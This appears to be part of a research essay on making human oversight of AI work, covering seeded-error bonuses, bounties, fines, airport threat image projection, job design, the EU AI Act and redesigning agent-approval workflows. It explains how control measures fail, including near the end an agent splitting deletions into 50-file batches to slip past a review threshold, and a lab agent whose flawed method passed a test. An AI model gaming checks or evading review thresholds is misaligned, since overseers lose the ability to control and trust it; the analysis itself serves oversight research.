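The reviewer has to decide how carefully to check before knowing which kind of item it is, so the expected gain on every item is ρμ(b)q(e) − c(e). Here μ(b) is how much the reviewer values the bonus, while q(e) and c(e) are again the chance of catching an error and the cost of effort. The reviewer adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

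ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the chance that the item is seeded, times the value of the bonus, times the extra chance of catching the error. The right side is the cost of the extra effort. The AI's error rate p does not appear because only seeded items earn a bonus, and the AI's output is always wrong on those. The reviewer can't tell which items are seeded, so they check ordinary items just as carefully.

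In the earlier pay example, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If the reviewer values money at face value, the condition becomes e = ρb. An employer who seeds errors in 5% of items and wants half effort (e = 0.5) must offer a bonus of 10 for each seeded error corrected. In 1,000 items, the reviewer sees 50 seeded errors, corrects 25 and earns 250, or 0.25 per item. This cost is the same at any p, whereas paying for correct outputs cost almost 50 per output at p = 0.01.

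Seeding makes it cheaper to pay for effort, but it doesn't make checking more useful. At an error rate of p = 0.01, half effort catches fewer than five real errors in the 950 unseeded items, so the bonuses are worth paying only if each error costs at least 53 units. This threshold is far below the 9,950 units under accuracy pay, but it rises to 526 at p = 0.001.

Making the seeded errors also costs money. At 5 units each, the 50 errors would cost as much as the bonuses. Seeding fewer items would reduce this cost, but each bonus would have to rise in proportion, to 100 if the employer seeded only one item in 200.

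In the model, reviewers must supply the right answer. If they could only approve or reject, they could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. To prevent this, the employer would also need to include items known to be sound and penalise reviewers for rejecting them.

### Simulated reviewers and recognisable errors

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated reviewers on two tasks. The first was to estimate how many Americans approved of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, using both AI predictions and human labels. The second was to estimate how strongly two properties of proteins are associated. For the same precision, the scheme cost about 80% less than standard methods in the first task and about 70% less in the second.

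The simulated reviewers responded to bonuses as the theory assumes, so these results show how much the scheme would save if the theory is right. In another simulation, reviewers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort, but the scheme still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. Neither simulation shows how real people would respond to the bonuses.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded errors. Yin and colleagues extend the model by replacing ρ with the reviewer's own estimate of the chance that an ordinary item is seeded. With a bonus of 10, a reviewer who puts that chance at 1% makes an effort of 0.1 on ordinary items instead of 0.5. A reviewer who can spot every seeded error at a glance makes no effort on the rest and still gets a perfect score.

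Employers can make seeded errors harder to recognize by reusing mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These are realistic, but the supply is limited. Altering correct outputs produces as many errors as the employer wants, though they may not resemble the AI's. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two. They also argue that unnatural errors do less harm in work such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes much longer than fixing it. This is convincing if the reviewer still has to read everything to find the error, but less so for a false step in a difficult argument, which someone can read carefully without noticing.

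### Bounties for real errors

An employer could instead pay a bounty B for each real error a reviewer catches. The reviewer's expected gain per output is pBq(e) − c(e), and in the example the reviewer chooses e = pB. To get effort e, the employer must therefore set the bounty at e/p. The reviewer earns it on a share pe of outputs, so the expected cost per output is pe × e/p = e², which is again 0.25 at half effort.

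The bounty is as large as the reward for each correct output under accuracy pay, and it motivates the same effort. It costs much less because the employer no longer pays for outputs that the AI got right by itself. Here is what half effort costs under each scheme:

| Scheme | Error rate p | Size of each payment | Payments per 1,000 outputs | Total pay per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct output | 0.01 | 50 | 995 | 49,750 |
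| Reward for each correct output | 0.001 | 500 | 999.5 | 499,750 |
| Bonus for each seeded error corrected | 0.01 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Bonus for each seeded error corrected | 0.001 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Bounty for each real error caught | 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Bounty for each real error caught | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | 250 |

The theorem that pay for accuracy must grow without bound applies when pay depends only on which final outputs are correct. It doesn't apply to a bounty, which rewards corrections. The employer can identify these by comparing the AI's first version with the reviewer's.

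But bounties become rare as the AI improves. At p = 0.001, a reviewer who handles 1,000 outputs a month would earn nothing in about 61% of months. Most people dislike such an irregular income and would want more money to accept it. Suppose a reviewer values a payment of b at √b. The expected cost of bounties is then 12.5 per output at p = 0.01 and 125 at p = 0.001, so it grows as 1/p again. Seeded errors cost this reviewer's employer 2.5 per item at any p, because the employer can keep ρ at 5%. These figures exaggerate the problem for someone who cares about yearly income rather than single payments, but they show why an employer might prefer to seed errors.

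The employer also has to know p to set the right bounty. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and the bounty stays at 50, effort drops from 0.5 to 0.05. Reviewers have to guess p too, but the employer can tell them ρ.

Someone must also check each error a reviewer claims to have found. If a reviewer catches five real errors in 1,000 outputs but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, the employer has about 55 claims to check. At 10 units per claim, checking them costs more than twice as much as the bounties. For a physics calculation that takes an expert a day to redo, checking a claim could cost more than the original review. A bounty also leaves q unknown, because nobody counts the errors the reviewer missed.

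Some teams have used bounties to build datasets. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), students checked examples that a language model had extracted from research papers. They earned $5 per example, but if another student found a mistake in their work, they lost $3 to that student. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), reviewers of video captions earned base pay if they found no errors and a bonus for fixing one, but were penalized if they were wrong. The penalty discourages false claims. Bounties suit this kind of work if errors are common enough to provide regular income.

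### Fictional threats at airports

Donald Broadbent, a psychologist who studied the vigilance decrement, noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors, according to Schwaninger and Wales. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image. EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many of these images, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

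These scores give some indication of how well people detect real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed the responses of 728 screeners at a European airport to 1.2 million inserted images, and the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. A projection score one standard deviation higher would raise an average screener's chance of passing from 79% to about 85%. However, screeners found the inserted threats more often than the smuggled ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that they catch 90% of real threats.

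All the screeners worked with inserted images, so the study can't show whether the images made them check more carefully. Their average score rose over four years, but they may have come to recognise some of the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

Measuring one person's performance also takes many seeded errors. About 100 seeded images were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, but a score that affected someone's job would need an average of 214. The average screener saw 345 every six months. Someone who reviews 20 AI-written reports a week, with 5% of them seeded, would need almost two years to see 100, and the employer would probably have replaced the AI by then.

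In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners judged that 34% of the inserted threat images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation. For example, a bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common with loose items in a tray than with packed bags, so a planted error may also stand out more in a short, simple output.

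The effect on scores seems to be small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that 83 screeners detected threats more easily when the threats were badly aligned with the other items. They estimate that without such images, the airport's miss rate would be 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

Covert tests avoid unrealistic images, but airport screeners may recognise the testers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat its local covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*. TSA officials suspected that local staff had failed to keep the earlier tests secret, and one smaller airport had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know.

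Managers can also fail to monitor a seeding programme. GAO found that almost 14% of US airports reported no results from inserted images in fiscal year 2013, partly because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had sent its data.

### Test items in data labelling

Companies that pay people to label data often mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites research in which rewards tied to these questions made workers more accurate, but notes that workers can collude to defeat them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a company with only a few golden questions has to repeat them, and workers may then flag them.

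Golden questions work less well when labellers start from an AI's answer. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a labeller who copies it will get about 99% of the golden questions right. Seeded errors avoid this because the answer shown to the labeller is always wrong.

Encountering errors may not be enough to make people more careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had labelled. Errors in the first three tables made little difference to how they treated the next seven. People also showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save themselves work. The model of Yin and colleagues leaves out this tendency because it counts only the effort of checking. A bonus for corrections would help offset it.

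Bonuses don't always prevent people from relying too much on an AI either. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters received a bonus for accuracy, but those who saw an AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters on the items that the AI got wrong. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and evidence did not do worse. This suggests that employers can sometimes achieve more by changing what reviewers see than by paying them extra. However, the bonus rewarded correct answers in general, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a bonus for catching the AI's errors.

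### Making the operator liable

So far, the reviewer has paid nothing for missed errors. Suppose the employer now fines the reviewer F for every wrong output that gets through. Half effort again requires F = 0.5/p, or 50 at p = 0.01. The reviewer then expects to lose 0.25 per output in fines and 0.125 in effort, and will take the job only for a wage of at least 0.375. The employer gets 0.25 back in fines, so the net cost is 0.125, half the cost of a bounty.

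But this calculation assumes that a reviewer at full effort would find every error. With the same fine and wage, a reviewer who could find only a fifth of the errors at full effort would make an effort of 0.1 and catch 2% of all errors. Fines would cost this reviewer 0.49 per output, and the effort would be equivalent to losing another 0.005. Together these exceed the wage, so the employer would have to raise the wage by about a third to keep a reviewer who catches so few errors.

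A reviewer who falls behind the AI earns less under bonuses or bounties, but never loses money by keeping the job. Fines would give the same reviewer a good reason to quit, though this prediction comes from a model and no one has observed it in staffing records.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, who uses an AI's advice to decide whether to do something risky. The professional can pay to check the advice, but the check may not reveal that the advice is based on false information. If something goes wrong, either the professional or the AI's developer must compensate the people harmed.

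In the paper's numerical example, an activity brings the professional 4 units but has a 30% chance of causing harm, which would cost other people 20 units and the professional's reputation 4. A check costs 0.2 units and exposes 80% of the advice based on false information. By the paper's formulas, a liable professional avoids the activity if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, checks favourable advice if it is right 57–95% of the time, and follows it unchecked above that. If a check exposes only 20% of the bad advice, the professional checks only when the AI is right 67–81% of the time. If a check exposes less than about 11% of the bad advice, it is never worth the cost.

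Liability therefore motivates checking only if the professional is good enough at it and the AI still makes enough mistakes. But in this model, making the professional liable gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy, because users can't observe the investment. Once the AI is so accurate that nobody checks it anyway, making the developer liable is better.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which professionals escape liability if they have checked. This encourages more checking, but a court must be able to tell whether the check took place. Professionals may also check just to protect themselves. They show that in low-risk activities, this wasteful checking is more likely when the professional is worse at detecting bad advice, because a check that finds nothing still shifts the liability to the developer.

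### Errors that are hard to plant or find

Seeded errors can restore a reviewer's effort, but they measure only how well the reviewer finds the kinds of errors the employer can plant. Suppose a reviewer at full effort would find every seeded error but only 20% of the AI's real ones. At half effort, the reviewer finds 50% of the seeded errors and 10% of the real ones, and the employer wrongly concludes that the reviewer is catching half of the AI's mistakes. Seeding the AI's past mistakes doesn't fully solve this, because the employer has only the ones somebody noticed, and a newer version of the AI may make different ones.

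The gap is probably small when a reviewer can check everything on a short list. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for a wrong figure in a short table of company results. It caught a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. That fits the assumption that a reviewer making full effort finds every error, at least when the reviewer is an AI and there are few places to look.

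A missing fact or argument may be much harder to notice than an inserted mistake. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had created each of the remaining seven by deleting information. It is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, so a journal can't use the 71% figure to predict how many real errors the best system would find.

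An employer may be able to plant errors as subtle as the AI's, perhaps with another AI's help, since damaging sound work is often easier than finding the damage. If the reviewer could find only a fifth of the errors at full effort, the employer would have to offer a bonus of 50 instead of 10 to get half effort. The expected cost would still be 0.25 per item, because the reviewer would earn the bonus less often, but the employer would catch only 10% of the real errors instead of 50%.

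Training might help more than a larger bonus if the reviewer lacks a learnable skill. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* reports that each new annotator received one and a half to three months of paid training before reaching 90% accuracy, and that this training was the project's largest single cost.

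## Redesigning oversight work so that it is worth doing

Bonuses, bounties and fines change what reviewers earn from checking, but not the work itself. An employer can also change which outputs reviewers see, how much time and power they have, and whether anyone tells them later if they were right, and these changes may help where financial incentives don't.

### Five features of a motivating job

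In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that people work better and stay longer in jobs with five features. In their theory, three of these make work feel meaningful: variety (using several skills), task identity (finishing a whole piece of work), and significance (the job's effect on other people). They also proposed that autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do the job, makes people feel responsible for the results, and that feedback tells them how well they did.

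Someone who approves an agent's commands all day has little of this. They read and click, and see one step of a task without its beginning or end. They can only say yes or no, and they rarely learn whether a command they approved caused trouble. The job is significant, since one bad approval could delete a customer's files, but almost every command is harmless, so the approver seldom sees that the job matters. These problems get worse when the AI outperforms the reviewer, who then corrects fewer outputs and gets no feedback from errors too subtle for them to recognise even afterwards.

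Hackman and Oldham combined the features into a score, with each rated from 1 to 7:

score = (variety + identity + significance)/3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose the approver's job rates 2 for variety, 1 for identity, 6 for significance, 2 for autonomy and 1 for feedback. The job then scores 6 out of a possible 343. A weekly report on which approvals had gone wrong might raise feedback to 4 and the score to 24, while raising variety from 2 to 5 would bring the score only to 8. Later studies found that adding the ratings predicts satisfaction about as well as multiplying them, so the ratios between these scores mean little. But the weekly report still looks like an easy first step, since many employers already know which of an agent's actions they had to undo.

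The theory is about motivation. A reviewer who cares a great deal about the work will still miss an error they don't understand.

### Twelve graders and an AI

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* applies SMART, a newer theory of work design, to people who check an AI's grading. SMART stands for work that is stimulating, allows mastery, gives autonomy, involves relationships and is tolerable. The 12 participants were students and researchers in computer science or psychology, and all had graded before. In groups of three, they first had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had found difficult, and in a second session they made paper mock-ups of the software they would have liked.

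Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. On reflection, they preferred to check where the AI was most likely to be wrong, such as on unusual answers, or where a mistake would matter most, such as for a student just below the pass mark. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about only taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more. This second approach may be more satisfying, but it finds only the marks that were too low.

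Several mock-ups sorted answers by the AI's confidence, so that a reviewer could start "where they need me most". Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it tempted them to go back to grading. One of these groups also added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other tutors.

The researchers drew up twelve points for designers to consider. Some concern the variety and meaning of the work, feedback, freedom over timing and method, and how well reviewers understand the AI and their own role. The rest concern relationships with colleagues, the AI and the people affected, a manageable workload, and clear boundaries between the reviewer's job and the AI's. Some of these goals conflict. For example, telling reviewers how many answers they haven't checked is useful feedback, but it may push them back into regrading everything. Giving a chatbot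 a human name may make the work more pleasant but the reviewer less critical.

The study is good evidence of what these 12 people disliked about checking. Nobody used the mock-ups to check anything, so the study can't show whether the mock-ups would help reviewers catch more errors. The participants could also grade the answers themselves, so they faced little or no capability gap.

### Fewer decisions, chosen by their stakes

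Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction before overseers of AI agents give important approvals, asking them for fewer and better-chosen decisions, monitoring their behavior, training them, limiting their workload and redesigning their roles. They based this advice mostly on research in other settings and didn't test it on overseers.

Asking reviewers for fewer decisions mainly helps them stay attentive. An employer can decide in advance what an agent may do alone, then have it finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. The reviewer then sees something closer to a whole task, and can notice when two changes that look fine separately don't fit together. The best sign that this might work is that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, though no experiment has randomly assigned reviewers to plans or prompts.

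To decide which actions a person should see, an employer can compare the cost of a review with the harm it prevents. A review is worthwhile if

pqL > cost of the review

where L is the loss from one harmful action that goes ahead. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a six-minute review costs $6. If 2% of the actions are harmful and the reviewer catches half of those, the review pays for itself only when a harmful action would cost more than $600. Reversibility matters because it lowers L. A badly renamed file may cost a minute to fix, while an email sent to every customer can't be recalled.

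In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best arrangement gave people the cases in which the AI's confidence was low. That supports routing by confidence, which is different from routing by stakes. An agent can have high confidence in an action that would delete the wrong database, and an employer who routes by confidence alone would allow that action without human review.

### Breaks, rotation and practice

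Breaks have better experimental support than most of these measures, since half an hour's rest reduced or removed the decline in performance among Mackworth's watchers. But if most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, a break every two hours comes much too late for someone watching a screen. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between tasks and sharing long-running jobs among several overseers. These are sensible ways to protect attention, but their effect on people who check AI agents is largely unknown.

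In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth proposes limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and reserving part of the day for other work. Hallsworth argues that some overseers have too much to verify and become exhausted, while others approve nearly everything and become passive. The same person can experience both in a day. Limiting volume helps exhausted overseers, but it could make things worse for passive ones by giving them even less to do.

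Regular practice without AI is meant to maintain the overseer's ability. Hallsworth recommends it, as do Mitchell and colleagues, and Bainbridge's account of fading skills gives a good reason for it. But there is little direct evidence on how much practice an overseer needs to stay able to find a strong system's errors. Practicing on live work can also lead to more errors. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the person in 10%, then 50 practice cases produce five errors on average instead of one. The employer can avoid most of these extra errors by having the AI check the person's answers before anyone acts on them, or by using old cases whose outcomes are known.

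Employers can also change who gets the job and what career it leads to. Mitchell and colleagues advise against setting targets for output volume and against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the AI's work is approved. The second is hard to follow with coding agents, because the programmer who approves a command usually wants the task finished. A proper career path may help keep overseers from leaving, but the US Air Force remained short of drone pilots for years after it created a career path for them.

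### Judging first, and getting help from another AI

Another common recommendation is to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which also gives employers a record of disagreements to study. But in the heart-sound trial, physicians who answered first did no better in the end. The method keeps the AI from influencing the first judgement, but many people still abandon that judgement when the AI disagrees. It also requires reviewers to do the whole task themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

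A second AI can instead point the reviewer to likely errors, which helps with both attention and ability. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer that didn't exist, so they were useful mainly for rejecting its false alarms.

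Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten errors, and a reviewer working alone finds three of them. A helper marks six of the errors and about 50 sound outputs. More than one in ten of the marked outputs contains an error, which should make the errors easier to notice. If the reviewer confirms 80% of the marked errors and still finds 30% of the unmarked ones, they catch six. If they stop reading the unmarked outputs, they catch 4.8. With a weaker helper that marks only three of the ten errors, a reviewer who reads only the marked outputs catches 2.4, fewer than they found alone.

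Reviewers seem to check less carefully where a helper flags nothing. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 that when detection software failed to mark a cancer on a mammogram, people using the software were more likely to miss the cancer than people reading without it. Reviewers can also defer to what a helper tells them, though the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* avoided this problem when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. A helper that shows reviewers where to look without giving its conclusion may therefore be safer, but this design works only if reviewers can understand the evidence.

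### Monitoring the overseers

An employer could watch for signs that reviewers have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether they catch deliberately planted errors. Only the last of these directly tests whether reviewers detect errors. They also warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance, which a manager could later use to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software times each review can leave the window open while doing something else.

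Careless approvals could also make later oversight harder, because developers often train AI models on people's ratings and choices. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This mechanism is plausible, but it is proposed as a possibility, without evidence that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They note that regulations and safety frameworks still require oversight, but that doesn't show it does any good. Their better argument is that an agent flexible enough to work for people with conflicting needs will sometimes do the wrong thing for one of them, however well its developer trained it.

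### Fruit flies in a biology lab

Samir Passi, who also worked on that paper, and Ranjit Singh studied a computational biology team that tests AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The research institute Data & Society published their findings in July 2026 as *The Oversight Fallacy*. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the agent's numbers passed the test. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the problem only by examining how the agent had worked.

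Reading everything an agent does is seldom practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidential birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words.

A well-chosen cue can replace some of that reading. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs' movement. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something has gone wrong. The cue takes seconds to check but misses other errors. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

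Passi and Singh conclude that overseers can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, have real control over it and can observe what matters. They recommend that developers let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, clearly explain the available controls, and choose what to display according to the task and the user's expertise. Organisations that use agents should obtain access to logs and the right to an independent review before anything goes wrong. They should also give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and add checks by teams and the wider organisation.

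The fieldwork shows how a correct-looking result can hide a bad method, but it doesn't test the recommendations. The team was also evaluating agents rather than relying on them for work, so it had more reason than most overseers to investigate a passing result.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of this advice a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants. The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,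 "as well as the necessary support".

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act on 27 July to postpone them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

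Article 26 of the Act requires overseers to be competent and trained, so Hallsworth is unfair to complain that the Act doesn't address their skills. Hallsworth's complaint that it doesn't address their attention or motivation is more accurate, unless courts or regulators decide that "necessary support" includes things like breaks and a reasonable workload.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks weak. Mackworth's watchers did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive, and people who know about a bias can still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a hospital can undo the effect of a developer's warning by giving radiologists only 20 seconds per scan.

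The meaning of "competence" is also unclear when the system is better at the task than any available person. Nobody may qualify if an overseer must be able to find most of its errors, but many people could if they only need to recognise when the system is working outside the conditions it was tested for. Langer and colleagues point out that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with requirements like these. The same difficulty probably arises in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, which they list as already enforcing similar but less specific rules.

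Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive the second check for police and border authorities. Otherwise, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so an organisation can concentrate people's attention on the decisions where it matters.

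### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such rules can do harm. Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the requirement creates a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and defend it by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve its use.

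Advisers in the Polish employment service, for example, had good reason to accept the algorithm's choices even when they disagreed. Even so, requiring human review remains popular with governments. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds the idea in the White House's AI policy framework and in emerging state legislation.

One could reply that Green's evidence counts against bad oversight, not all oversight. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature from someone who can't find errors wouldn't count. They also want several layers of oversight, in which some people correct single outputs while others look for patterns over weeks or enforce the rules. This is a better definition, but it answers Green only if somebody measures the reduction in harm. Otherwise,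 an agency can adopt the definition and still cite its powerless official as proof of oversight.

Another reply is that dropping the requirement could leave nobody with the authority to stop a harmful system. That would be a real loss, but Green's argument allows for keeping someone with that authority. Green objects to treating that person's presence as proof that the system is safe.

Green's alternative has a weakness too, because the officials who approve an algorithm may know less about it than its developer does. But they have weeks to consider one decision and can ask for test results, so they have a better chance of catching problems than an official with a queue of several hundred cases. Green's objection seems right where nobody has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

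### Replacing 1,000 approvals a day

Suppose a firm has one person who decides whether to approve 1,000 agent actions a day, spending ten seconds on each. Ten of the actions are harmful, and two of those would be serious and hard to reverse. The approver catches 14% of the harmful actions, about the same share as Anthropic's testers caught.

The firm redesigns the job. An automatic check examines every action and blocks 80% of the harmful ones. The person makes only 20 decisions a day, on the actions that are hardest to undo, and spends six minutes on each. In the remaining time, they audit 50 of the week's other actions, at just under five minutes each. We assume for now that all the serious actions reach the person, who catches half of the harmful ones the check missed.

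| Per day | 1,000 approvals | Automatic check alone | Check, 20 decisions and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of a person's time | 167 | 0 | 167 |
| Minor harmful actions that go ahead, out of 8 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Serious harmful actions that go ahead, out of 2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the automatic check. The person halves the serious harm that remains, by stopping one seriously harmful action a week in 100 decisions. That could easily justify the salary if each such action would cost the firm $100,000. But it depends on the person's ability to recognise serious problems. If the agent's work is so far beyond them that they recognise only a tenth of these problems, 0.36 harmful actions a day go ahead, which is hardly better than having no reviewer.

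The new job has more variety and autonomy, and the person sees more of each task. If the 20 decisions are about plans, the person can also reject a harmless plan because it isn't what the firm wants, and so visibly affect the work even when the agent makes no mistakes. But only 2% of the decisions involve a harmful action, and people in search experiments miss many targets when targets are that rare. Six minutes per decision gives the person time to look but doesn't guarantee that they will.

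The audit would rarely catch a harmful action. About 4,850 minor actions pass the check each week, and eight of them are harmful, so a random sample of 50 has only an 8% chance of including one. Even if the check broke completely, the sample would include a harmful action in only about one week in three. The firm would learn of the failure much sooner by running known harmful commands through the check every day. It could also audit the actions that the check passed with the least confidence. If half of the harmful actions that passed were among the least confident 5%, a sample of 50 from that group would include at least one about 60% of the time, but it would miss any harmful actions that passed with high confidence.

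The firm also stops looking at most of the routine work, so the reviewer may lack the background to judge the 20 decisions, much as Bainbridge's operators lacked a feel for the plant. An agent could use a bad method that produces acceptable numbers, like the one that measured a single fly, and this might get past both the check and the reviewer. Someone reading all 1,000 actions could in principle have caught it, but probably wouldn't have at ten seconds per action.

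The rules for sorting actions can fail too. If the firm sends every deletion of more than 100 files to the reviewer, an agent that deletes 50 files at a time can remove thousands without anyone reviewing them. This could happen by accident, or because the agent has learned what gets through without delay. The firm therefore needs to limit daily totals as well as single actions.
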